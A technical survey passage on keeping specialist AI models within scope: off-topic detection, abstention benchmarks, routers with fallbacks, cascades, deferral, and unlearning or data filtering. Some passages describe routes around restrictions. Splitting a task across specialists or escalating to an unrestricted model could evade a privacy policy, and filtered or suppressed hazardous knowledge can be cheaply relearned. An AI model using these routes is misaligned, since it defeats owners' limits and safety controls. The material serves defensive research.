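Shaheen and Mendelson tested the method on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2. They compared it with a likelihood ratio between the original model and a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text. They used a news collection with four topics and treated one topic at a time as in scope. With the smaller model, the feature method's AUROC was 0.88 to 0.98, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the likelihood ratio. Many errors were on texts that could belong to more than one topic, such as technology articles about company earnings, which the method accepted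 as business news.

The likelihood ratio was better than the feature method at catching very different text. When a set of newsgroup posts was in scope and film reviews were not, the feature method refused 62% of in-scope posts in order to catch 95% of the reviews, while the likelihood ratio refused less than 1%.

The feature method also did badly on CLINC150, a collection of user requests with 150 narrow purposes in scope. The method's AUROC was 0.74 with the smaller model and 0.84 with the larger one. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to separate such specific purposes. A scope this broad may also produce so many feature pairs that few requests look unusual. The method seems best suited to a specialist model that covers one coherent topic and receives off-topic requests from neighbouring topics.

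### Unanswerable questions and reasoning models

A specialist also has to recognise in-scope questions that it cannot answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one, the user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer.

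Kirichenko and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. Their abstention was worse even in maths and science, the subjects their training had focused on. For one reasoning model, a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve abstention and sometimes reduced it. The models' reasoning often contained expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite. The researchers suspect that rewarding only correct answers trains models to sound sure. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both the reasoning models and the original models.

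*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in newer open models. The reasoning models abstained less reliably than people or their own non-reasoning versions. They needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to detect that information was missing, but then kept reasoning. A training reward that penalised the extra reasoning improved abstention by 14.7% on average.

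The strongest recent models do not abstain reliably either. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant only for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. Abstention rates varied much more between models. With the correct option present, one model never abstained, while Astra abstained 63% of the time. On *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first, but each passed only about 58% of the task pairs.

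Training can reward abstention directly. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, give a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and c for abstaining, with c between 0 and 1. The best policy is then to answer when the chance of being right exceeds c, which is Chow's rule with a refusal cost of 1 − c. But ordinary reinforcement learning can get stuck. With c = 0.4, a small model ended up abstaining on every training problem, because it produced too few correct answers to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximise

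(1 − c) · log P(correct) + c · log(1 − P(wrong)).

The first term falls without limit as the probability of a correct answer approaches zero, which discourages the model from abstaining on everything. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model could originally solve only about a fifth of the problems, so at this setting it abstained on nearly three quarters of them.

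The training used only maths problems, but the caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score, which counts both missed and needless abstentions, was 0.677, compared with 0.590 for a standard model of the same size. However, the reward does not teach the model to refuse off-topic requests, because a correct answer to one would still receive a reward of 1. To teach this, an owner would have to count such answers as wrong during training, which again requires a varied set of off-topic examples.

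## Routers that decide which specialist answers, if any

An owner can train a single model to refuse off-topic requests, but a system with several specialists must also choose among them. A router usually scores each specialist against the request and picks the one with the highest score. Some specialist always has the highest score, even when none fits, just as the colon classifier always had a most probable tissue type. Suppose a system has specialists for tax, contracts and immigration, and a user asks how to fix a bicycle chain. If the scores are 0.21, 0.18 and 0.12, the router sends the question to the tax specialist.

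Three designs can avoid this:

- A central router compares the request with every specialist and uses a fallback if none fits. The fallback can be a general model, a person or a refusal.
- A coordinator passes the request to the specialists, and each one accepts or declines.
- A cascade tries one model first and escalates to another if the first is not confident enough.

### A central router with a fallback

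Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, add a fallback to a central router. Each specialist has a short text description, and a retrieval model, which measures how well two texts match, scores the query against every description. The router then computes the gap:

g = highest score − median score.

If the gap between the top score and the median score is above a threshold, the top specialist gets the query; otherwise, it goes to a general service. A query that matches every description moderately well has a high top score but a small gap, so it goes to the general service. With three specialists, the median is the second-highest score, so a query that fits two of them equally well is also treated as off-topic. This is less of a problem with 14 specialists, because about half of them would have to fit equally well.

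The threshold depends on the number of specialists, K:

T(K) = c₀ + c₁ ln K.

The threshold has to rise as specialists are added, because the gap between the highest and median scores gets larger for off-topic queries. The gap probably grows because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, while the median hardly moves. If off-topic scores were independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the average gap would be 0.85 with three specialists and 1.70 with 14. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more of the same off-topic queries each time the owner adds a specialist.

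Srun and colleagues find the two constants for each retrieval model as follows:

1. They take 100 off-topic queries and a pool of 14 specialists.
2. For each K from 3 to 8, they form every possible group of K specialists. In each group they find the 90th percentile of the off-topic gaps, and they average this over the groups.
3. They fit c₀ and c₁ to the six averages by least squares.

This requires no in-scope queries. If both constants were 0.1, for example, the threshold would be 0.21 with three specialists and 0.36 with 14. The smaller system would send a query with a gap of 0.30 to a specialist, while the larger one would send it to the general service.

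In the main test, each specialist was a subject from the MMLU exam benchmark, with 100 questions. The 300 off-topic queries were customer questions to a bank and everyday requests to an assistant. The table shows results for Qwen3-Reranker-4B, a model that reads the query and a description together. The fixed threshold was calibrated for three specialists.

| Specialists | In-scope queries sent to the right specialist, fixed threshold | Same, adaptive threshold | Off-topic queries sent to the general service, fixed threshold | Same, adaptive threshold |
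|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| 8 | 90.6% | 89.9% | 68.0% | 81.7% |
| 14 | 82.6% | 81.5% | 46.3% | 80.7% |

Even with the adaptive threshold, overall accuracy fell from 97.50% with three specialists to 81.35% with 14. Most errors with 14 specialists were on in-scope queries, and the threshold cannot fix those errors. The choice of subjects may explain part of the fall, because Srun and colleagues added them in only one order.

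The fault in the fixed threshold is also hard to see in overall accuracy. With 14 specialists, the fixed threshold's accuracy was 76.24%, only about five points below the adaptive threshold's, although more than half of the off-topic queries reached a specialist. For the two other retrieval models in this comparison, the adaptive threshold also raised the share of off-topic queries sent to the general service, from 32% to 72% for one and from 66% to 94% for the other.

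The benefit depends on how common off-topic queries are. If 200 of 10,000 queries are off-topic, the adaptive threshold would keep about 69 more of them away from the 14 specialists, but it would also send about 112 more in-scope queries to the general service. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the general service answers those in-scope queries.

Srun and colleagues also tested language models as routers, giving each one all the descriptions and the option to choose none. The best, Qwen3 32B, was 86.88% accurate with 14 specialists. The best retrieval model was less accurate, at 82.47%, but about 30 times faster. Llama 3.1 8B sent only 26% of off-topic queries to the general service, so a router can fail to reject off-topic queries even when it has the option to choose none.

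Another option is to write a description for the general service and have the router choose between it and the specialists. Srun and colleagues argue against this because the description would have to cover everything outside the specialists' subjects and be rewritten by the owner whenever the off-topic queries changed. With the threshold, the router only has to check whether some specialist stands out.

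The constants transferred fairly well to a second test, which had questions from nine medical specialties and off-topic questions on subjects such as history and marketing. With the constants unchanged, six retrieval models sent 74% to 99% of the off-topic questions to the general service. But they sent only 36% to 66% of the medical questions to the right specialist, probably in part because the specialties overlap.

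Neither test used off-topic questions from neighbouring subjects, such as physics questions for a system with a chemistry specialist. These would probably be harder to catch than questions about bank cards. The specialists were only text descriptions, so the results measure routing, not answer quality. Srun and colleagues expect the method to reach a limit in larger systems, because the gaps of in-scope and off-topic queries overlap more as K grows. They suggest choosing a group of specialists first and then a member of that group, but have not tested this.

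### Routers on unfamiliar queries

Unlike ADAPT, many routers learn from records of which model did well on which past queries, and they can fail on new kinds of task. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested routers that choose between language models and scored each choice by the quality of the answer minus a penalty for its cost. One common router finds the 100 training queries closest in meaning to the new one and picks the model that did best on them.

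When the researchers held a whole family of tasks out of the training data, this router did no better than always using the best single model. It scored 0.6615 on one benchmark and 0.7529 on another, compared with 0.6618 and 0.7575 for the best single model. On average, a single training family supplied 78% of a new query's neighbours on the first benchmark and 84% on the second. That family was usually close in topic or format, but it was rarely the one that best predicted which model would do well.

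Torti and colleagues got better results by comparing the activations that queries produced in a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. With the same nearest-neighbour rule, the scores rose to 0.7007 and 0.7731. This method more often matched queries that needed the same answer format, though this did not fully explain the gain.

Learned routers have often generalised badly in other tests too. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two existing routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5% on three unseen tasks, compared with 64.5% for always using the largest model. The paper's own router reached 66.1%. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models, reports that several recent methods, including commercial routers, do not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) reports that more varied training data helps, and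 that many studies test routers only on familiar queries.

The routers in Torti and colleagues' experiments always pick a model. This is more harmful when the candidates are narrow specialists, because there may be no good candidate for a query, whereas general models can give a passable answer to many queries.

### When each specialist accepts or declines

If specialists choose their own work, the coordinator does not need an accurate description of each one. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for answering questions about large collections of data files. Each helper agent studies one group of files. A main agent posts a request on a shared "blackboard", and any helper that can contribute responds. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system averaged 28.5% across three benchmarks, compared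 with 24.0% when the main agent assigned work to named helpers. It cost about 1.8 times as much per question. Every question needed files from the collection, so the experiment does not show how often helpers respond when none should.

Showing a request to every specialist gives each one a chance to accept it wrongly. Suppose there are 14 specialists and each accepts 5% of foreign inputs. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all of them decline a foreign input is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, so the probability that at least one accepts it is about 0.51.

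Correlation between the mistakes changes this figure a great deal:

| How the specialists' mistakes are related | Foreign inputs accepted by at least one | Average number of specialists accepting each of these |
|---|---|---|
| No two accept the same foreign input | 70% | 1 |
| Independent | 51% | 1.4 |
| Correlation of 0.30 between any two | 22% | 3.2 |
| Identical | 5% | 14 |

In the row with a correlation of 0.30, 10% of foreign inputs are deceptive. Each specialist accepts 41% of the deceptive inputs and 1% of the others, which still averages 5%. Positive correlation concentrates the mistakes on fewer inputs. If the specialists' scopes do not overlap, the owner can catch many of these mistakes by refusing any input that several specialists accept. ADAPT's gap works similarly because it is small when many specialists score highly.

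General language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been independent. Shared errors may not explain all of this difference, because some applicants were probably a poor fit for the job.

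Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model at 90.5%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in small models, whose errors on numerical estimates had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values.

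These studies measured the answers of general models, not whether specialists accept foreign inputs. Specialists fine-tuned from one base model may share its weaknesses, but their different subjects could make their mistakes differ. A veterinary specialist might wrongly accept a question about horse feed that a tax specialist would reject. The figure for specialists could therefore be above or below 51%, and the owner can measure it by sending the same foreign inputs to all of them.

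An owner who wants at most 5% false acceptance overall, whatever the correlation, has to limit each specialist to 5%/14, or 0.36%. This can cause many more false rejections. With the old camera's scores in the earlier worked example, reducing a gate's false acceptance rate from 5% to 0.36% would raise its false rejection rate from 40% to 79%.

### Specialists that explain why they decline

A coordinator can recover from a refusal more easily if it knows the reason. Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, trained specialists to give one in an assistant for merchants at the e-commerce company Shopify. One specialist builds groups of customers and another answers questions about a shop's performance. Both are fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-32B, and a larger model coordinates them. A specialist can decline for four reasons:

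- The request is ambiguous.
- The meaning is clear, but some information is missing.
- The specialist does not have the required capability.
- The request belongs to another specialist.

It also writes a short explanation. For example, if a merchant asks for customers who might buy shoes wholesale, the specialist returns a question about what would count as a sign of wholesale interest. Without this training, it searched for customers who had viewed products tagged "wholesale", and the assistant reported that there were none.

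To get training examples, Xie and colleagues had people label about 1,200 requests and used the labels to refine the instructions for four language-model judges. The judges then labelled real requests, and a request was used as an example to decline only if all four gave the same reason for declining it. The final training set had 12,767 requests to answer and 1,086 to decline.

The share of correct responses rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four reasons in the prompt, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. Nearly all the gain came from the customer-group specialist, where about 24% of requests called for a refusal. Under 2% of requests to the shop-performance specialist called for one, and its answers did not improve. A language model graded these responses, but human experts also found that success on 2,000 real requests rose from 71.5% to 84%.

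According to the experts, 93% of the specialists' refusals were correct, but the specialists declined only 70% of the requests they should have. The reported figures imply that about a fifth of all requests called for a refusal. If only 2% did, and the specialists' error rates stayed the same, about half of the refusals would be correct.

Xie and colleagues estimate a one-time training cost of $3,293, compared with about $90,000 a month to check every request with one judge at 10 million requests a month.

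### Cascades and learned deferral

In a cascade, the first model answers if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise the next model takes over. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for two models. If using the second model costs c, the system should defer input x when

P(second model right | x) − P(first model right | x) > c.

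The first model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if the second model is equally reliable on every input, because the difference between their chances of being right then depends only on the first model. A specialist's reliability varies between inputs, so the decision also depends on how likely the specialist is to be right about each one. Suppose deferring is worthwhile only when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than c = 0.1. The first model has a 60% chance of being right about each of two pictures, while the second has a 90% chance on picture A and a 20% chance on picture B. Only picture A is worth deferring, but the first model's confidence is the same for both.

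Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with a first model trained on all ImageNet classes and a second trained on dog pictures and only a few others. A threshold on the first model's confidence did worse than a rule that also used the second model's confidence, because the threshold could send non-dog pictures to the dog specialist. But that rule has to run both models on every picture, so it saves no computation. They trained a small network to predict, from the first model's probabilities, whether the second would do better. The network also beat the confidence threshold, especially when the system sent few pictures to the second model. But when the second model had seen 8% of the non-dog training pictures, one version of the network overfitted.

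In a cascade that tries a specialist first and then a general model, the specialist's confidence comes closer to being enough to decide which model should answer, provided the general model is about equally reliable on all inputs. The cascade still fails when the specialist is confident about an input outside its domain.

The rule also fails when no label is valid. Both models are then certain to be wrong, so deferring gains nothing and the first model answers. The system needs refusal as a third option, with its own penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for deferral and 0.3 for refusal, the expected penalty for such an input is 1 for answering, 1.1 for deferring and 0.3 for refusing. Jitkrittum and colleagues leave out-of-distribution inputs to future work.

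Deferral to a person follows similar reasoning. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier with an extra output for "defer". The system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best answer. For a training example with correct label y, the loss is

−log p(y) − [expert is right] · log p(defer),

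where the bracket is 1 if the expert labelled the example correctly and 0 otherwise. Suppose the most probable label has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has 90%. The best possible outputs are then 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for the label and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for deferral, so the system defers.

Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, based on people's labels, that was right about 95.2% of the time. The classifier answered 52% of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right. The combined system was 96.3% accurate, better than both the expert alone and a method that compared separate estimates of the classifier's and expert's confidence (95.1%).

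Training needs examples of the expert's decisions for only some images, because a second model can estimate the rest. All these examples came from the same ten classes, so, as with SelectiveNet, training does not teach the network to defer on images from outside those classes.

### The fallback and the system's scope

The fallback determines what the whole system will answer. When ADAPT handles an off-topic query correctly, the user still gets an answer from the general service. If that service is an unrestricted general model, the system's scope is unlimited, however narrow its specialists are. This suits an owner who uses specialists to save money or improve answers in a few subjects, but not the owner of the clinical research software described earlier, whose assistant must not give a diagnosis.

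The threshold can be stricter when the fallback is a capable general model than when it is a refusal, because the general model can still answer in-scope queries that the router wrongly rejects. Srun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile over the 95th because rejecting an in-scope query "loses an answer the user asked for". That reason applies more to a refusal than to their fallback, a general service. In their validation tests, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile raised the share of off-topic queries caught from 92.1% to 96.8% and lowered correct routing of in-scope queries from 85.2% to 82.1%.

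Other systems use fallbacks that keep the scope narrow. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. The assistant declines off-topic messages before searching its documents, and directs users to people or other resources when the documents do not cover a question. In *Scriptorium* (2026), a library search system, the router asks the user to clarify a request if its confidence is below 0.7. In *AgentGate* (2026), the router can reject or defer a request on grounds such as safety or privacy. It also has a separate option to answer directly, which can widen the scope because the router may use it when no agent fits.

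Automatic escalation can widen the scope too. Business Standard describes NeMo Switchyard, a routing tool from NVIDIA that can move a coding task to a stronger model when a smaller model's work fails its tests. If a specialist declined a task because the owner had forbidden it, the same kind of rule could pass the task to a model without that restriction. The reasons in EARS do not fully prevent this. One of them, "missing capability", covers both functions that nobody has built and filters for customers' age and gender, which privacy policy rules out. A coordinator should look for another way to do the task only in the first case.

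Splitting a task into parts creates two further problems, the first of which is needless refusals. If a gate independently refuses 5% of valid parts, about 40% of in-scope tasks with ten parts will have at least one part refused.

A task can be out of scope even when each part passes its specialist's gate. In one EARS example, a merchant wants a group of customers who visited the shop several times but never bought anything. The customer-group specialist declines, so the coordinator asks another specialist to tag those customers and then has the first one build a group from the tag. This is a good result, but a similar sequence could get around the privacy policy. One specialist could tag everyone who bought products aimed at older men, and the other could turn the tag into a customer group. Better gates would not stop this, because both requests are in scope. In addition to the gates, the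 owner has to check the original request and the combined result.

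## Whether abstention removes a capability or hides it

A refusal gives no sign of whether the model behind it could have answered. Suppose a tax assistant declines every medical question. Its model could be in any of three states:

- The weights can answer medical questions, but a gate withholds the answers. The skill is hidden.
- The weights cannot answer them yet, but a little more training would teach them to. The skill is within reach.
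- The weights cannot answer them and would need about as much training as a new network. The skill is absent.

### Two tests

The owner can tell these states apart with two measurements. One is the model's score on medical questions with the gate switched off. The other is the amount of medical training data the model needs to reach a set score, compared with what an untrained network of the same size needs. Here are made-up results for questions with four options, where guessing scores 25% and the set score is 60%:

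| Model | Score with the gate off | Training questions needed to reach 60% | Share of what an untrained network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model behind a gate | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| General model after an attempt to remove its medical knowledge | 25% | 4,000 | 2% |
| Model trained from scratch on tax text alone | 25% | 160,000 | 80% |
| Untrained network | 25% | 200,000 | 100% |

With the gate off, only the gated model scores above chance. The general model with its medical knowledge suppressed needs training on 4,000 questions to reach the set score, while the tax-only model needs 160,000. The owner has to decide how much training still counts as "within reach", based on who might do it and what they could afford.

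The figure of 4,000 does not prove that medical knowledge survived in the weights, because a general model can already read, while an untrained network has to learn to read before it can learn medicine. To check for surviving knowledge, the owner also needs a comparison with a model of the same size trained on the same text minus the medical part. If that model also needs about 4,000 questions, the removal worked as well as never teaching the subject.

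Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on a biology benchmark where random guessing should score 25%. They discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) fix the amount of data instead of the score, training every model on the same small sample of the removed subject (about half a million tokens in their main experiments). They then calculate each model's compute ratio, the fraction of its training an ordinary model needed to perform equally well. In an experiment with children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, even before any extra training. Other stories had taught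 it most of what it needed, so leaving a subject out of the training data does not reduce the skill to zero.

### What a gate or a trained refusal leaves behind

An external gate leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it removes no capability. This applies to detection scores, conformal tests and routers, and to VALID, which keeps its general model intact.

Trained refusal is a less clear case, because it changes the weights and has no separate gate to switch off. Yunis and colleagues studied this change in Mistral-7B-Instruct by measuring the cosine distance between each prompt token's internal representation before and after training, at each layer. Preference training and fine-tuning on refusals each changed only the representations near the end of the prompt. The disruptive loss changed them throughout the prompt, and a model trained with fine-tuning and then the disruptive loss showed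 both patterns. The contrast was clearest for the kinds of request the models had learned to reject. On unseen tasks, the disruptive loss had a much weaker effect, but still a larger one than fine-tuning or preference training.

This suggests that a model fine-tuned to refuse still processes most of an off-topic request as before, and that the refusal arises only just before the reply, which would mean the skill is hidden. Yunis and colleagues use the same pattern to explain why the disruptive loss holds up better against adversarial prompts. But cosine distance only measures how much a representation has moved, and a skill could be destroyed by a small change or remain easy to recover after a large one.

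There is evidence that skills can survive large changes to a model. O'Brien and colleagues used the disruptive loss to suppress a language model's knowledge of hazardous biology, but the suppression quickly stopped working when they trained the model further on unrelated text. An owner who updates a specialist with new in-scope data could accidentally undo its refusals in the same way.

Even a model that behaves exactly as if it lacked a skill may still have it, and a test of outputs alone can miss this. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two matched almost perfectly. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it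 much faster. A new network trained to copy the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

### Leaving the skill out of the training data

The simplest way to ensure that a specialist lacks a skill is to train it from scratch on narrow data, but some narrow skills are very hard to learn that way. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) shows this with an artificial task in which a network receives a string of bits and must classify the number of ones among certain bits as odd or even. Four simple subtasks use four bits each, and a hard subtask uses all 16 of those bits.

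None of the 40 networks trained only on the hard subtask learned it within 2 billion examples. When the training data also included the simple subtasks, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples. The networks probably learned to solve the simple subtasks first and then combined the results. A specialist for a task like this may have to keep skills its owner never wanted, because the main skill is built from them. Michaud and colleagues caution that the task is contrived and that narrow data is enough in many real domains, such as driving.

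Narrow training data does not guarantee a narrow model either, since the integration network described earlier solved some problems that its data generator could not have produced.

Data filtering keeps the training broad but leaves out one subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, without documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their strict filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder filter used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and restored about half of them. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the training compute.

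The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general benchmarks. On the removed subject, they scored at chance when they evaluated each answer separately from the other options. They resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million relevant tokens, more than ten times as much training as was withstood by models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training.

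*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, despite that resistance, someone with suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100 in computing time. The paper also tests specialist models trained on protein sequences with viral proteins left out. In the largest, which had 3 billion parameters, filtering reduced the correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 on average, but had almost no effect on other proteins.

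Further training restored nearly all of the lost performance for under $80. It took at most about 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the 315 billion originally used to train each model. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

Training on permitted data also restored part of the skill. Training the largest filtered model to predict mutation effects in non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of viral measurements and 33% on another. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models gained nothing from training on unrelated text, possibly because the protein model was trained on the same task with different proteins, while theirs was not.

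Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest model only matched an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams and lost a little ability in biology. Restoring it to the unfiltered model's level on medical text took 13 times as many tokens as restoring a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training.

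### Absence does not produce abstention

A model that lacks a skill may still attempt tasks that require it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models kept answering medical questions, sometimes fluently but falsely. One answer gave cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips.

Filtered models can still learn to refuse. After refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easier to learn after token filtering because the model only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection, and it has a similar limit. The filtered models could recognise medicine, but had trouble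 telling neurology from infectious disease.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A specialist with a search tool may therefore do tasks that it could not do from its weights alone. The disruptive loss complemented filtering by blocking this use of the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a helpful passage together.

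### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering the training data requires labels for all of it and a new training run. Lee and colleagues propose a method that needs far fewer labels. They first suppress the unwanted skill with a standard unlearning technique, then train a new network to copy the suppressed model's outputs. The new network learns the behaviour shown in those outputs, while most of the hidden skill stays in the old model's weights. In some tests, the new networks relearned the removed skill almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

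Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model. Its weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. At α = 0 the copy is undamaged, and at α = 1 nothing of the old model remains. With α = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before the noise is added. The damaged copy then learns to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. A larger α made the removal more durable but the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computing power, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

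These results came from small models. On Gemma-2-2B, the method made suppressed knowledge of hazardous subjects harder to recover, but the model's score on a general exam was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training. The outcome also depends on the unlearning step. In the arithmetic tests, one unlearning method had reduced accuracy on the retained skills to 62% before distillation, compared with 80% for another, and distillation worked less well after the first method.

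### Pruning and removable parts

Filtering and distillation, as tested here, remove one named subject. The owner of a specialist model usually wants instead to keep one subject and remove everything else. Michaud and colleagues tried to do this by pruning, which deletes the neurons that matter least to the task being kept.

In one experiment, researchers trained networks on two families of odd-or-even subtasks, then pruned them to keep a hard subtask from one family. Even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted subtask, a little further training often recovered part of the unwanted one. The two skills shared neurons, and the amount of overlap varied greatly with the random starting weights.

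Pruning worked better after extra training on the wanted subtask with a penalty on the weights:

λ · Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} θ_i²).

Each group g contains the weights of one neuron, so a neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5λ to the loss. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero instead of shrinking all the weights a little. In their example, Michaud and colleagues could then prune the network further and could not recover the unwanted subtask at any level of pruning.

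Pruning can also make a small specialist with less data than distillation or training from scratch. This was true both for recognising handwritten even digits at 97% accuracy and for predicting Python code with Llama-3.2-1B, which was retrained briefly after pruning. But Michaud and colleagues did not test these specialists outside their narrow tasks, so the unwanted skills may have survived. Deleting random parts of Llama worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that its Python skills were spread across the network.

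An owner can avoid some of this entanglement by controlling where the model stores a skill during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), examples of the unwanted subject update only a reserved set of weights, which the owner later sets to zero. Roland and colleagues give each sensitive subject its own module, which the owner can switch on or off for different users. In the experiment with children's stories, the average compute ratio on the topics the owner kept was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. A single training run produced five versions of the model with a fifth of the compute needed for five filtered ones. The removed skills were about as hard to recover as skills removed by filtering.

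Moving a skill after training is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge in an existing model into removable parts. Removing those parts left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score on a hazardous biology benchmark in the remaining weights. A further clean-up step removed those points.

### Reusable skills from procedural training

A specialist trained only on the output of a simple program may have no hidden knowledge of medicine or Korean, but it can still learn skills that transfer to other tasks. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on procedural data, such as balanced brackets, and then on a different task. They compared each one with an identical network that skipped the first stage, much like the second test above. Training on brackets first raised accuracy from 10% to 98% on a task that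 required retrieving one value from a list of 30 pairs.

Shuffling the training sequences erased the benefit, so the order of the symbols mattered. Shuffling the learned weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, also sharply reduced accuracy. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* that part of the benefit still remained for sorting and language modelling after the weights were shuffled, so some of it came just from better-sized weights.

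The head start varies by task and can be negative. The table shows accuracy after first-stage training on either removing repeated symbols from a list or predicting a cellular automaton (a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule). "Reversed addition" means adding numbers written backwards.

| First stage | Retrieval | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 59.1% | 76.4% | 82.7% |
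| Removing repeats, all weights kept | 18.9% | 53.4% | 44.6% | 93.5% |
| Removing repeats, only attention layers kept | 88.9% | 81.1% | 54.4% | 98.1% |
| Cellular automaton, all weights kept | 10.5% | 69.6% | 91.0% | 76.9% |

Learning to remove repeats made reversed addition much harder to learn. The retrieval results also show that the second test, retraining a specialist without resetting any layers, can underestimate how close the specialist is to having a skill. The network that kept all its weights seemed to have gained little, but its attention layers contained a skill that became useful once the researchers reset the other layers.

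Jiang and colleagues report smaller gains on ordinary data. After a brief procedural training stage, models needed 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematical text to match models that skipped this stage. The web-text model still needed about 360 million tokens, so its language ability was hardly hidden in the weights beforehand.

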